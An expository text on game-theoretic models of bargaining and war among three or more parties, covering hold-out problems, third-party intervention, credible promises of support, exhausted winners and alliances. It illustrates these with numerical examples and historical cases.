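Even if no group can gain by fighting, the parties still have to agree on one division of the prize. Suppose a deal needs everyone's consent, the parties take turns making proposals, and each round of delay shrinks the prize by a tenth. With two parties, the standard theory predicts a single result, in which the party that proposes first gets about 53% of the prize and the other accepts the remaining 47% at once.

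The economist Avner Shaked showed that three parties can agree on any division of a prize, depending on what they expect, as long as a round of delay reduces the prize's value by less than half. Suppose everyone expects a very unequal division in which A gets little, and A proposes something fairer. Out of a prize of 1, A can't offer more than half to both B and C, so at least one of them gets half or less. That party can refuse if it expects the others to give it the whole prize in the next round, which would be worth 0.9 after the delay. A therefore gains nothing by proposing a fairer deal.

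This can't happen with two parties, because a proposer can be sure that the other party will accept any offer above 0.9. Even the whole prize in the next round would be worth no more than that. A proposer facing two others can't offer both of them more than 0.9. Three rational parties could still agree at once on any of these divisions if they all expected it, but the theory gives them no reason to expect the same one. If A and B expect different divisions, each may reject reasonable offers while it waits for the one it expects.

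When every signature is necessary, each party also has a reason to hold out for a larger share. Suppose peace would save A, B and C 0.1 each, and A and B have already signed. If C refuses, A and B save nothing. They would rather give up most of their savings than let the deal fail, so C can demand nearly the whole 0.3. Each party would therefore like to sign last, and all of them may wait for the others.

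The temptation to hold out grows with the number of parties. The last of three parties to sign can hope to triple its gain, and the last of ten can hope to multiply it by ten. A clause that binds nobody until everyone has signed protects A and B from committing too early. But C can still refuse at the last moment, as can any armed group that can continue a civil war alone.

Legislatures avoid this problem by letting a majority decide. In *Bargaining in Legislatures* (1989), David Baron and John Ferejohn model a legislature in which a randomly chosen member proposes a division and a majority can accept it. If the proposal fails, the next proposer is also chosen at random. When there are three members and they lose almost nothing by waiting, each expects about a third from starting again. The proposer needs only one more vote, so it offers one member about a third, keeps about two-thirds and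 gives the other member nothing. The proposer and the member offered a third vote for the division, and the bargaining ends.

In terms of the core, this situation is even worse than the first example, because any two members can take the whole prize from the third and no war destroys part of it. The members still reach an agreement immediately because the rules make the first successful vote final, so the member that gets nothing can't reopen the question by offering one of the winners a better deal. An actor that expects 0.2 from a war has no reason to accept a vote that gives it nothing, so armed actors can use majority rule only if the losers would do worse by fighting or if someone can force them to comply.

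Private information also becomes a bigger obstacle. Suppose the parties to a peace agreement need a monitoring force, which costs 1.5 for each party it covers. The force is worth either 1 or 3 to each party, with equal probability, and only that party knows which. Nobody can force a party to join or to pay more than it is willing to.

Two parties can solve this problem. The force costs 3, so it is worth having unless both value it at 1. They can agree that if both report a value of 3, each will pay 1.5, and that if only one does, that party will pay 2 and the other 1. A party that values the force at 3 might pretend to value it at 1 in order to pay less. But if the other party also reports 1, there will be no force. The party gains 1.25 on average by being honest and 1 by pretending, so it tells the truth.

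With three parties, each is more tempted to understate the force's value, because either of the others might pay. Even the best possible scheme then misses almost a fifth of the agreements worth having. With a hundred parties, the force is almost certain to be worth its cost, yet no voluntary scheme could fund it more than 2 percent of the time. One party's report hardly ever decides whether the force goes ahead, so a party that values it at 3 can safely claim to value it at 1. A scheme can persuade such parties to be honest only by charging them little more than 1, which doesn't cover the cost of 1.5 per party.

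George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite proved a general version of this result in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents* (1990). If the total cost rises in proportion to the number of parties, and the cost per party exceeds the lowest value a party might place on the project, the chance of a voluntary agreement falls towards zero as the number of parties grows. A government can escape the problem by taxing everyone, including those who claim not to value the project, but actors with no common authority need each party's consent.

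## How does an outsider who may join change what two rivals will accept?

An outsider can change a settlement without being a party to it. Suppose A and B are dividing a prize, and C wants no share but might fight on B's side. A deal still has to satisfy only A and B, so a settlement always exists if everyone knows what C will do. In Gallop's model, by contrast, the third player has its own policy to pursue, which can make a settlement impossible.

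When A and B were evenly matched and war cost each of them 0.1, the bargaining range ran from 0.4 to 0.6. If C is certain to help B, and this cuts A's chance of winning to 0.3, the range moves down to between 0.2 and 0.4. Its width stays the same because A's and B's costs haven't changed. C's readiness to fight is worth a fifth of the prize to B, even if A and B settle and C never fights.

*Third-Party Intervention and Strategic Militarization* (Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues, 2022) reaches a similar result in a model where the rivals also decide how much to arm. In this model, most kinds of intervention change the terms of peace but not the expected loss from war.

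### When only one side knows what the outsider will do

Gallop notes that much of the earlier work on additional players concerns what the players don't know about each other. For example, suppose C is equally likely to join or stay out, and only B knows which. War now reduces A's and B's payoffs by 0.05 each.

B accepts any demand up to 0.35 if C will join, and up to 0.55 if C will stay out. A can therefore be sure of getting 0.35. If A demands 0.55 instead, it gets that much half the time, when C stays out. The other half of the time, C joins and A fights both B and C, which is worth 0.3 − 0.05 = 0.25 to A. The higher demand yields 0.40 on average, more than the sure 0.35, so A makes it despite the even chance of war.

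Uncertainty about C does not lead to war in this example if A and B share it. If B didn't know C's intentions either, both would put A's chance of winning at 0.4, and B would accept any demand up to 0.45. A would demand 0.45 and get it peacefully. B averages 0.55 whether or not it knows C's intentions, so A bears the whole expected cost of the wars that occur when only B knows them. A would benefit from learning what B knows, but B would claim to have C's help whether or not it did.

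War can become less likely when an outsider is more likely to join. With these costs, A makes the risky demand as long as C's chance of joining is below two-thirds. War then breaks out whenever C intends to join, so a 60 percent chance of joining means a 60 percent chance of war. Above two-thirds, A makes the safe demand and there is no war.

The gamble also becomes more attractive as war becomes less destructive, since A loses less if B refuses. This is a problem for outsiders who want to limit suffering, because interventions that make war less destructive for everyone also increase the probability of conflict, as Meirowitz and colleagues find in the working version of their paper.

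Secret promises of help create the same kind of uncertainty. In a study of secret alliances, Muhammet Bas and Robert Schub conclude that a state with hidden support and an opponent unaware of it can both be too optimistic to settle, according to a summary in Chicago Policy Review's *Causes of War*.

### Bargaining with the outsider in mind

So far C's decision has been fixed in advance, but A may be able to influence it. Suzanne Werner argued in *Deterring Intervention* (2000) that attackers limit their demands to keep third parties out.

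Suppose B holds the whole prize and A would fight only for the part it demands. C cares about B's share as much as B does, but would lose the equivalent of 0.15 of the prize by joining a war. C's help would reduce A's chance of winning by 0.2. If A demands the whole prize, joining saves C 0.2 on average, which is more than the 0.15 it would lose, so C joins. If A demands only 0.7 of the prize, joining saves C just 0.14, and C stays out.

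With a war cost of 0.1, A can expect 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 from fighting both opponents for everything, and (0.5 × 0.7) − 0.1 = 0.25 from fighting B alone for 0.7. The smaller demand also improves A's bargaining position, because B would concede up to 0.45 to avoid fighting alone but no more than 0.4 if C would help. Limiting the demand only works if C believes that A will stop at 0.7. If A could come back for the rest, C might do better to fight now.

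The target of a demand also has to decide how far to rely on C. *Target Concessions in the Shadow of Intervention* (Yuen 2009) shows that targets will still make concessions when intervention is certain. An outsider shifts the range of settlements and deters larger demands, so the target can keep the peace by conceding less. By contrast, scholars have often explained concessions by a target's doubts about whether help would come, and have worried that reliable support would make a target reckless.

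In the first example, when C is certain to help, B expects 0.6 of the prize from war after costs of 0.1. If A demands 0.35, B concedes because it keeps 0.65. C's help has reduced the most B will concede from 0.6 to 0.4, but A has also lowered its demand. Whether support leads to war depends on whether A lowers its demand by as much as B lowers its limit. An outsider can also press B to settle. Fang, Johnson and Leeds (2014), in *To Concede or to Resist?*, find that a target that values a formal alliance highly may concede when its ally advises it to.

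Some outsiders affect bargaining without promising help to anyone. In *Deadly Triangles*, Allen, Bell and Clay (2018) used two large datasets of military disputes and international crises to study why weak states sometimes resist the demands of major powers. They found that resistance depends partly on whether the weak state has a rival next door, and on how that rival gets on with the major power. In their examples, from the period after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Pakistan was less likely than other weak states to resist American demands, and Iraq was more likely to. A plausible reason is that Pakistan's rival, India, could have gained American favour if Pakistan refused, while Iraq's rival, Iran, might have taken advantage of any sign that Iraq was weak.

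### Should an outsider take sides?

Favretto (2009), in *Should Peacemakers Take Sides?*, argues that a major power is more likely to bring peace when it strongly favours one side, or neither, than when it favours one only mildly. If it strongly favours one side, both sides are certain that it will use force to impose an agreement, so they settle. If it favours one side only mildly, they doubt that it would fight, and negotiations tend to fail. If it has no favourite, it looks for an agreement that both sides can accept, which makes peace likely again.

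The earlier example gives roughly the same pattern. A makes a safe demand when C will almost certainly join and gambles when C might join. If C will certainly stay out, A makes the higher demand and B accepts it. But Favretto's neutral power also helps the rivals find a deal. She supports her argument with American and British interventions in the Balkans. These cases can show how the mechanism might work, but not how common it is.

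Studies of civil wars also suggest that a mediator who favours one side can still help. *Leanings and Dealings* examined every civil war mediation by an international organisation between 1975 and 2004, and found that organisations whose members had supported both sides did better than those whose members had stayed out of the war. *Bias and balance in civil war mediation* (2023) offers a reason: when there are several mediators and each side has a friend among them, the government and the rebels can both worry less that the other will break the deal.

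This evidence is about balance between mediators with different loyalties, so it only indirectly supports Favretto's claim about a single biased power. Mediators also choose which conflicts to enter. If those with ties to the combatants tend to enter conflicts that are already close to a settlement, they will look more effective than they are.

An outsider may change what rivals will accept without threatening force. Beardsley and Lo (2014), in *Third-Party Conflict Management and the Willingness to Make Concessions*, find that mediation, and especially arbitration and court rulings, can make rivals more willing to accept a lopsided deal. A ruling makes it harder for either side to go back on the deal and lets a leader blame the judge for an unpopular concession.

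### When can an outsider's promise be believed?

If B can't convince A that C will help, perhaps C can. *Diplomatic Signaling among Multiple States* (Trager 2015) shows that A can sometimes believe C's promise to help, even if C makes it in private and has no reputation at stake. C seems to have the same incentive to bluff as B, since a promise alone might win B a better deal. But the promise also makes war more likely, because B takes a harder line when it expects help. If C didn't intend to fight, it wouldn't want B to end up in a war alone, so it would have a reason not to make the promise.

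In Trager's model, C first says whether it will support B. B then demands a share of the prize from A. If A refuses, B can keep what it already has or fight. If B fights, C decides whether to join. C cares about B's share as much as B does.

Suppose B already holds 0.7 of the prize. It would win a war with probability 0.2 alone and 0.75 with C's help, and war would cost it 0.01. War costs A either 0.01 or 0.25, with equal probability, and only A knows which. C is willing to fight if war costs it 0.2 but not if war costs it 0.9, and only C knows which cost it faces. These numbers come from Trager's illustration, except for B's chance of winning alone and the even odds about A's costs, which fit his conditions.

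If everyone believes that C will help, an A with low costs expects 0.24 from war and will let B have up to 0.76. An A with high costs expects nothing from war and will give up everything. Either type of A would accept a demand for 0.76, but B does better on average by demanding the whole prize, which is worth 1. B then has an even chance of getting the prize and an even chance of a war worth 0.74 to it, for an average of 0.87.

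If an unwilling C promised help, half the time B would get everything, and half the time B would fight alone and expect only 0.2. The average is 0.6, less than the 0.7 B already has, so an unwilling C doesn't promise help. A willing C expects 1 half the time and 0.75 − 0.2 = 0.55 the other half, for an average of 0.775, so it does promise. A and B can therefore believe whatever C tells them. Without a promise, B doesn't dare fight and keeps 0.7 in peace.

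C's promise to help B is believable only because making it carries a real risk of war. If A were very likely to back down, even an unwilling C would make the promise and accept the small risk of leaving B to fight alone, so the promise would not show whether C was willing to fight. If A were very likely to fight, even a willing C would rather keep quiet. With these numbers, C's statements are informative only if the probability that A has low costs is between 0.375 and about 0.67. B must also be weak enough to need help. If B could win alone with probability 0.5, an unwilling C would gain by bluffing, because B would do reasonably well without C's help.

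A more powerful C can make war more likely. Suppose C is willing to fight nine times out of ten, as in Trager's illustration. In the example so far, war breaks out half the time when C is willing and never when it isn't, for a total probability of 45 percent. Now suppose C's help would raise B's chance of winning to 98 percent. If A were sure that C would join, even an A with low costs would concede 0.99, and B wouldn't risk a war over the remaining 0.01. C could then promise to join without having to fight, so an unwilling C would make the promise too, and A and B could no longer believe it.

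If A and B ignore what C says and rely on the nine-in-ten estimate, an A with low costs will concede only about 0.91, because B might have to fight alone. B prefers to gamble on getting everything, so war breaks out half the time, up slightly from 45 percent. In a tenth of these wars, C stays out and B has only a 20 percent chance of winning. The increase in war depends on A and B ignoring C altogether. If an unwilling C bluffed only occasionally, its promise would keep some value, and war could become rarer than before.

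Trager also finds that C can't credibly promise to defend B only if A attacks first. If a war ends in complete victory for one side, C's reasons for joining are the same whoever started it. For its promise to be credible, C would have to care about something else, such as whether others take its advice seriously in future. This matters for Taiwan, which the United States tries to protect without encouraging it to declare independence. Trager argues that if the United States supported independence, even in private, China would be right to conclude that the United States was more willing to fight, because US support would make Taiwan bolder.

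### Britain's promises in 1938 and 1939

Trager looked for this reasoning in diplomatic documents from before the Second World War. German officials thought British support was making Czechoslovakia stubborn. A German memorandum from August 1938 argued that the Czechs would become reasonable only once Britain and France made clear they wouldn't fight. Britain eventually signalled that it would allow Germany to take the Sudetenland, a border region with a large German population, and the Czechs gave way.

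The following year British planners worried that a pact might make Poland and Romania unwilling to compromise and so start a war before Britain was ready. The foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, urged the Polish government to consult Britain before doing anything irrevocable. This caution may have made Britain's support less convincing. In mid-August 1939 Hitler argued that Britain wouldn't defend Poland, because the Poles would have been more "cocky" if Britain really stood behind them. Britain declared war on Germany on 3 September.

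The documents show that leaders inferred Britain's intentions from the behaviour of the country it supported, as Trager's model predicts, but not how much these inferences mattered. Hitler also noted that Britain had refused Poland financial help, which would have been a reason to doubt Britain's support even in a theory with only two actors. Trager acknowledges that leaders also considered other things, and that nobody had yet tested the model's main predictions statistically.

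The mechanism doesn't apply to every promise of support. If Germany invaded Belgium, Britain might want the Belgians to resist even if it couldn't help them at once, because an enemy could use Belgium to attack Britain. Even if Britain were unwilling to help, it would have no reason to avoid emboldening Belgium, so Germany would learn little from its promise.

### The wars that outsiders prevent

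The effect of outsiders is hard to measure because an attacker that expects someone to help its victim may not attack. In *War Expansion and War Outcome*, Gartner and Siverson (1996) use this idea to explain why most wars never involve more than the original two participants. They argue that attackers choose targets that they expect will get no help and that they can defeat one-on-one.

Counting the wars that outsiders join can greatly understate their influence, because the prospect of their joining also prevents wars. Imagine 100 states that a stronger neighbour would like to attack, half of which have a protector that would certainly fight for them. The neighbours attack 20 of the 50 unprotected states and, because they misjudge the protector, 2 of the 50 protected ones. Outsiders therefore join only 2 of the 22 wars. But if the neighbours would otherwise have attacked both groups equally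 often, the protectors prevented 18 wars.

The record can also make help look less effective than it is. An attacker that expects intervention and goes ahead anyway is probably stronger or more determined than most, so it may do well despite the intervention. Alastair Smith raised the same problem of a biased record in *To Intervene or Not to Intervene* (1996).

Gartner and Siverson found that, as they had predicted, attackers in wars between 1816 and 1975 won most often when the war was one against one and least often when the target received help. They conclude that attackers behave like predators. The result also fits the simpler explanation that help makes a target harder to defeat. The attackers' overall record is more suggestive. In a database of wars compiled by Lindley and Schildkraut, the side that started a war before 1900 won more than 70 percent of the time, as one would expect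 if attackers chose their targets carefully.

Better statistics can only partly solve the problem. Signorino and Tarar (2006), in *Unified Theory and Test of Deterrence*, criticise tests of deterrence theory that use standard models of yes-or-no outcomes, because these models leave out how each state acts on what it expects the others to do. Gartner and Siverson used one of these models. *Taking Sides in Wars of Attrition* (2017) raises similar doubts about estimates of intervention's effects and identifies pressures that make it hard to predict which side an outsider will join. Attackers may therefore misjudge outsiders quite often, and the wars that result are the ones in which researchers can observe an intervention.

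One way around the problem is to compare places where people expect intervention with places where they don't, whether or not it ever happens. In *Preventing Civil War*, Cunningham (2016) did this for states subordinate to a more powerful one. He argues that if a powerful state would step in to save a government, rebels have almost no chance of winning and don't start a war. He found strong support for this, as more subordinate states had civil wars less often.

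This could partly be because powerful states prefer stable partners. But Cunningham also found that these governments were more repressive and that their opponents turned more often to other forms of dissent. The bargaining model would also predict this, since a government certain to win a civil war has little reason to offer its opponents anything.

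## What happens when bystanders gain from a war that weakens its winner?

A bystander can affect two rivals even if it would never fight for either. Fighting uses up soldiers, money and equipment, so the winner may be too weak to protect what it has won. A rested bystander can then take some of it.

Suppose A and B are evenly matched over a prize worth 1, and war costs each of them 0.1. A third actor, C, gains nothing by attacking either while both are strong. But if they fight, C will have an even chance of defeating the weakened winner and taking the prize, at a cost of 0.1. C therefore expects to gain 0.4 by attacking, and the winner must give C at least that much to be left alone.

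A still wins half the time, but it now keeps only 0.6 of the prize when it does. War is worth 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.2 to A, down from 0.4, and the same is true for B. Both now prefer a settlement to fighting if it gives A between 0.2 and 0.8 of the prize. Without C, the range was 0.4 to 0.6. The range has widened by 0.4, the amount C would take, because A and B together lose as much when C takes part of the prize as they would if that part were destroyed.

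The wider range can prevent wars that private information would otherwise cause. In Jackson and Morelli's example, B risked a low offer because it didn't know whether A was strong or weak. If C would take 40% of the winner's prize, a strong A expects only 0.75 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.35 from war. B can then keep 0.65 by offering A 0.35, while the low offer still gives B 0.5 on average, so B makes the safe offer. B would do the same whenever C could take more than a fifth of the winner's prize.

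A bystander, C, also changes the example of preventive war, in which B expected 4 from attacking at once and at most 3.8 from waiting until A was stronger. If C will take 40 percent from the winner in either year, B expects only 2 from attacking. A's later threat also becomes weaker, so B can keep up to 6.68 by waiting.

C can protect a weak actor even if it has promised that actor nothing. If A holds half of the prize and would win a war with probability 0.8, then without C it could get 0.7 by threatening war. With C nearby, A expects 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.38 from war, less than the half it already has, so B can ignore the threat.

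A study summarised in Chicago Policy Review's *When Does War Transpire?* hypothesises that when several powers are about equally strong, attackers are cautious because they are uncertain whether another power will join the war and change its course. But uncertainty about C has the opposite effect if B knows what C will do and A doesn't.

### Why a bystander may want a war

C gains 0.4 if A and B fight, so it has a reason to set them against each other. Suppose A and B each hold half of the prize. A would lose 0.3 by going to war, so C could pay A 0.35 to attack and still gain 0.05.

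If B knew about the payment, it could make A a better offer. With C's money, A expects 0.55 from attacking. B could raise A's share to 0.6 and keep 0.4, which is twice what B expects from war. C can't outbid B, because C would gain at most 0.4 from the war and B would give up more than A needs to stay at peace.

A secret payment is more dangerous because B doesn't know that it has to offer more. But A and C would have trouble trusting each other. If C pays in advance, A can keep the money and stay at peace. If C promises to pay after the war, A will have to collect the debt when it is exhausted and C is about to exploit its weakness.

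Bystanders may find it easier to prolong a war that has already begun, by helping whichever side is losing. *Intervention and Peace* (2017) argues that outside support can prolong conflicts by keeping the two sides in balance. Its examples are the Vietnam War and the conflict between Israel and neighbouring Arab countries, which it contrasts with the American Civil War and the Second World War, which ended within about five years. The comparison is only suggestive, because outsiders may choose to support wars that would have been long anyway, and almost no major power was still outside the Second World War by its end.

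### Waiting to fight last

Imagine three equally strong actors who will fight until one is left. Two fight first, and the winner then fights the third. Even if the winner fully recovers before the second fight, the first two each survive with probability 0.25, while the third survives with probability 0.5 because it only has to win once. If exhaustion cuts the winner's chance in the second fight to 0.3, the first two each survive with probability 0.15 and the third with probability 0.7.

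Nobody wants to fight first under these conditions. This reluctance can keep the peace for as long as waiting is safe for all three, but it can also lead them to leave resisting a rising power to someone else.

An actor that expects a war anyway may try to remove the bystander first. In the earlier example, C's presence lowers A's expected value from war by 0.2, because A wins half the time and then loses 0.4. A would gain by removing C first if it expected to lose less than 0.2 in doing so. But while A fought C, B would be the rested bystander. If A succeeded, the range of settlements that both A and B prefer to war would shrink back to 0.4–0.6, and they would have one less reason to avoid war.

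A could instead pay C to stay neutral, but C will be most tempted to break its promise after the war, when A is least able to punish it.

### The three-person duel

A well-known puzzle about three people with pistols shows how the weakest of three can have the best chance of survival. They take turns shooting, from weakest to strongest, until one is left. The weakest hits one time in three, the middle one two times in three, and the strongest every time.

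The weakest shooter should shoot into the air. The middle shooter will then aim at the strongest, who would otherwise kill it on the next turn. If the middle shooter hits, the weakest gets the first shot in a duel with it and wins with probability 3/7. If the middle shooter misses, the strongest kills it because it's the more dangerous opponent. The weakest then has one shot at the strongest and hits with probability 1/3. The weakest's total chance of survival is (2/3 × 3/7) + (1/3 × 1/3), or about 0.40.

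If the weakest aimed at the strongest instead, its chance would fall to about 0.31, because after a hit the middle shooter would fire at it next. Aiming at the middle shooter would lower its chance further, to about 0.26, because after a hit the strongest would kill it with the next shot.

The weakest shooter doesn't always do best. The table shows how the chances change if the winner of the fight between the other two shoots half as accurately afterwards, or if the gap in skill is larger.

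| Version of the duel | Weakest survives | Middle survives | Strongest survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit probabilities of 1/3, 2/3 and 1 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| Same, but the first fight halves its winner's accuracy | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Hit probabilities of 1/10, 4/5 and 1, without exhaustion | 0.12 | 0.70 | 0.18 |

In the original version, fighting does not exhaust anyone. The weakest player benefits because the other two fear each other more than they fear it, and because it gets the first shot at the survivor. Exhaustion increases this advantage, but a bystander that is weak enough will still lose to the survivor.

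The two stronger shooters can't easily combine against the weakest, because if the middle shooter killed the weakest, the strongest would kill the middle shooter on the next turn. They would do better to stop shooting, but the rules don't allow a settlement.

### When strength keeps changing

Actors that can settle may have to do so repeatedly as their strength rises and falls. Krainin and Wiseman (2016) model this problem for any number of countries in *War and Stability in Dynamic International Systems*. In their model, everyone is fully informed, and each country's strength changes partly by chance and partly with how much it consumes. If the countries are patient enough, valuing the distant future almost as much as the present, war is inevitable and quickly spreads to all of them. By contrast, war never happens in Krainin's one-period model with three players.

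Wiseman (2016), in *When Does Predation Dominate Collusion?*, sets out the reasoning in a similar model of firms, which he says applies naturally to war between countries. The firms can share a market or fight a price war until all but one are bankrupt. He assumes that firms can go bankrupt in a price war but not while sharing the market, and that every firm's financial strength keeps changing, so each will eventually be the strongest for a time.

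Suppose two firms could fight a price war that would leave both without profit for four years and then give the winner the whole market permanently. The stronger firm would win with probability 0.7. If it values each year's profit 10 percent less than the previous year's, the war is worth about 0.46 of the market to it, so it would prefer an equal split. If it discounts by only 1 percent a year, the war is worth about 0.67 of the market, so it would prefer to fight.

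The weaker firm would promise its rival two-thirds of the market forever, but it will want two-thirds for itself once it becomes the stronger firm. Its rival therefore attacks while it still has the advantage. This is the commitment problem behind preventive war. Wiseman notes that Powell considered economic growth too slow to cause war in this way, but argues that the prospect of large, gradual shifts in power may be enough.

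If a monopolist would earn as much as n very patient firms could earn together, sharing the market breaks down when a firm at its strongest has more than a 1/n chance of being the last survivor. If the firms can earn more together than a monopolist would, that chance has to be higher for sharing to break down. In one of Wiseman's examples, two firms together earn twice what a monopolist would, and they can always keep sharing the market.

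In Wiseman's basic case, no firm can stay out of a price war, because if one firm sets its price at zero, none of the others can make a profit. Countries can often stay out of each other's wars, which might make peace possible again. Suppose the strongest of three countries would defeat one neighbour with probability 0.7 and then, exhausted, defeat the other with probability 0.4. Its chance of being the last survivor is 0.28, less than a third, so it would prefer a permanent equal share. If it recovered enough to win the second war half the time, its chance would be 0.35 and it would prefer to fight.

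Wiseman does show that outsiders can keep rival firms at peace if the outsiders might enter the market later. A newcomer may be willing to fight one remaining firm but not several that would fight it together. For example, if entry costs 30% of the market's value, it is worthwhile with a 50% chance of winning the whole market but not with a 25% chance. A firm that has eliminated its rivals may therefore face one challenger after another, so the original firms may do better to keep each other in business. This is one possible outcome of the model. In others, competition keeps prices lower.

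A researcher told Quartz about a similar result, using the taxi companies Uber and Lyft as an example. If Lyft ran into trouble and a stronger company might replace it, Uber would compete less fiercely so that Lyft could survive. If no stronger company was likely to replace Lyft, its weakness could set off a price war.

Krainin and Wiseman find that peace between countries with limited patience is easier when they are equally strong, or when something preserves the inequalities between them. Two of Wiseman's examples about competing firms suggest why. In one, two firms share the market peacefully while they are equal because each may soon become stronger, but they fight whenever one gets ahead. In the other, they keep the peace by giving the stronger firm 90 percent of the profit, which leaves it less to gain from a price war and can help it stay ahead for longer.

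Adding countries doesn't consistently make peace easier or harder. Each has a smaller share to lose but more rivals to defeat. Wiseman gives one case where two or three firms can share a market but four can't, and another where two or four can but three can't. A war might therefore stop once enough actors are gone, well before only one is left. Krainin's dissertation, *Commitment and conflict*, adds that changes in strength may cause war by leading allies to switch sides.

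### Exhausted winners in history

Wars between great powers should often leave the winner exposed. *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* quotes John Mearsheimer, who defines a great power partly by its ability to seriously weaken the strongest state even while losing a war to it.

The clearest example is the much older war between the Byzantine and Persian empires, which lasted from 602 to 628 and which the Byzantines won. Within fifteen years Arab armies had taken Syria and Egypt from the Byzantines, and by 651 they had destroyed the Persian empire. Exhaustion from the war probably wasn't the only reason, since the Arabs had also recently united under Islam. Bystanders can deter a war only if the rivals see the danger before they fight, and probably neither empire saw the Arabs as a serious threat.

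In 1866 Napoleon III of France, the bystander, wrongly expected Prussia and Austria to wear each other out and hoped to gain territory as a result. He encouraged Italy to ally with Prussia, which made war more likely. But Prussia won the decisive battle in less than three weeks and later refused his demands. Fear of French intervention still helped end the war, because it was one reason Bismarck, the Prussian minister-president, pressed for a quick peace on mild terms.

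A bystander can also wait too long. In September 1939 Stalin was content to see Germany, Britain and France weaken one another. But Germany defeated France in six weeks in 1940, and in 1941 it attacked the Soviet Union, drawing on the resources of much of Europe.

Whether a bystander can take advantage of a weakened winner depends largely on how much the war destroys and how much the winner captures. Suppose A and B each have 4 units of strength and C has 3. If A and B fight a war that destroys three-quarters of their combined strength and the winner takes over the rest, the winner has 2 units and C is stronger. If the war destroys only a quarter, the winner has 6 units, twice as many as C. Even a badly weakened winner is safe if it recovers before C notices or can mobilise. C must also be able to seize something it values, which is easier when the prize is land or an oil field than when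 it's a policy C doesn't care about.

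## Do alliances prevent wars or cause them?

An alliance is a promise of help that one country makes to another before a war, usually in a treaty. It can prevent a war by convincing an enemy that it would have to fight both countries. It can also cause a war by making the protected country bolder or alarming the enemy into attacking.

Snyder (1984), in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*, describes two conflicting fears that every ally has. One is abandonment, in which a partner promises help and then stays out. The other is entrapment, in which a partner draws its ally into a war the ally wouldn't have chosen. A firm promise eases the partner's fear of abandonment but makes the ally that gives it more likely to be entrapped. A vague promise limits that risk, but the partner may lose confidence and look for another ally or make its own deal with the enemy.

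How a country treats its enemy also affects its ally. Standing firm reassures the ally but may encourage it to take risks. If the country makes concessions, the ally may wonder whether its own interests will be conceded next. Snyder thought this dilemma was worse when there were several great powers, as in the decade before 1914, because allies could change sides. In the Cold War they had few other partners to turn to.

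### How support emboldens an ally

Suppose a weak country B has an enemy A and a patron C, a stronger country that might protect it. B holds 0.3 of a prize worth 1 and, fighting alone, would beat A with probability 0.3. War costs A and B 0.1 each. B expects only 0.2 from fighting, less than the 0.3 it holds, so it can't credibly threaten war. A expects 0.6 from fighting and already holds 0.7, so it has no reason to attack.

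If C promises to help, B's chance of winning rises to 0.6, and C also bears half of B's costs. B now expects 0.55 from war and A expects 0.3, so B can demand as much as 0.7 of the prize and A will concede it. C's promise has more than doubled B's share, which C may not have intended. When an ally takes a harder line like this because it expects support, it is called emboldenment. But as long as A is certain that C will fight, there is no war and C isn't entrapped.

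The danger of war arises when A is unsure whether C will fight for B. Suppose B knows, but A knows only that the chance is 55 percent. Without C's support, B can still make the same demand it would make with that support, then back down if A refuses. So refusing gives A a 55 percent chance of a war worth 0.3 to it and a 45 percent chance of keeping its 0.7, for an average of 0.48. A will therefore concede at most 0.52. But when B has C's support, it expects 0.55 from war, so it demands more than 0.52, A refuses, and B and C go to war against A.

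If B had to bear all its own costs, war would be worth only 0.5 to it, and it would settle for 0.52. C's contribution to the costs therefore leads to war here. Economists call this moral hazard, meaning that people take more risks when someone else bears part of the cost. With the contribution, A and B are certain to settle only if A thinks C is at least 62.5 percent likely to fight, compared with 50 percent without it.

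Benson, Meirowitz and Ramsay (2014), in *Inducing Deterrence through Moral Hazard in Alliance Contracts*, agree that allies don't take the full costs of war into account, but argue that this moral hazard can also help to deter an enemy. An enemy may decide not to challenge a country that a patron's promise has made readier to fight. This makes the promise a stronger deterrent, as long as the enemy notices the change in time.

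An alliance can even provoke a war before it takes effect. Suppose C needs a few years to train B's army and station troops in B's territory. A expects 0.6 from attacking B at once. Once the alliance is ready, B will be able to get 0.55 by fighting, which leaves A with 0.45 at most. If the prize will last for decades, A does better to start a preventive war now. C could avoid this by offering less help. If its help raised B's chance of winning only to 0.4, A could still keep up to 0.65 and would have no reason to attack.

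### Conditions, ambiguity and control

A patron would like to protect its ally without encouraging it to demand more. Suppose B now holds half of the prize, more than it could defend alone, and the other numbers stay the same. If C promises to help B in any war, B is safe but can demand 0.7 of the prize. If C promises to help only when A attacks first, A expects 0.3 from attacking and B expects 0.2 from starting a war without C's help, so both prefer to keep the half they have.

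Brett Benson's *Constructing International Security* (2012) counts 259 alliances formed between 1816 and 2000 to deter threats to an ally. The most common promise, made in 139 of them, applied only if a country outside the alliance started the conflict. Another 74 promised to defend the ally whatever happened, and 46 were ambiguous because they didn't oblige anyone to fight automatically.

A conditional promise depends on the patron's ability to tell who started the fighting. In the 1950s Chiang Kai-shek's government on Taiwan also held small islands just off the Chinese mainland. Benson points out that it would have been hard to know which side was to blame for a clash there, so Chiang could have provoked the Communists and then called for American help. Trager found that a patron may also be unable to convince anyone that it would stay out if its ally attacked first.

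The condition can also give a reluctant ally an excuse to stay out. Under the Triple Alliance of 1882, Italy had to help Germany and Austria-Hungary only if they were attacked without provocation. In 1914 Italy declared Austria-Hungary the aggressor and stayed neutral. This kept Italy from being entrapped in its partners' war, but they saw it as abandonment.

Another remedy is to keep both sides uncertain about whether C would fight. If A and B both put the chance at one half, A expects 0.45 from attacking and B expects about 0.38, so each would rather keep its half of the prize. In this example, any chance between one-third and about 86 percent would deter A without making it worthwhile for B to start a war.

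Ambiguity works only if the two sides make similar guesses about the chance. If A has reason to think it is 20 percent and B has reason to think it is 90 percent, A expects 0.54 from war and B expects 0.515. These add up to more than the whole prize, so no split satisfies both sides and they fight. Benson concludes that conditions are sometimes better than ambiguity and sometimes worse.

A patron can also control its ally's decisions. The 1954 American treaty with Taiwan was ambiguous, since each side promised only to act according to its "constitutional processes". In accompanying notes, Chiang's government also agreed to use force only by joint agreement, except in an emergency. An ally that needs permission to attack is less able to entrap its patron. But the patron has to monitor the ally and shares the blame for anything it approves. If the patron also limits the ally's weapons, the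 ally becomes harder to defend.

### Fighting to win an ally

A patron, like the weaker country it protects, may worry about abandonment. It can spend years building up an ally that then deserts it. *Fighting to Be Friends* (Yoder and Cohen, 2025) shows that a country may go to war against a patron's enemy to prove that it would be loyal.

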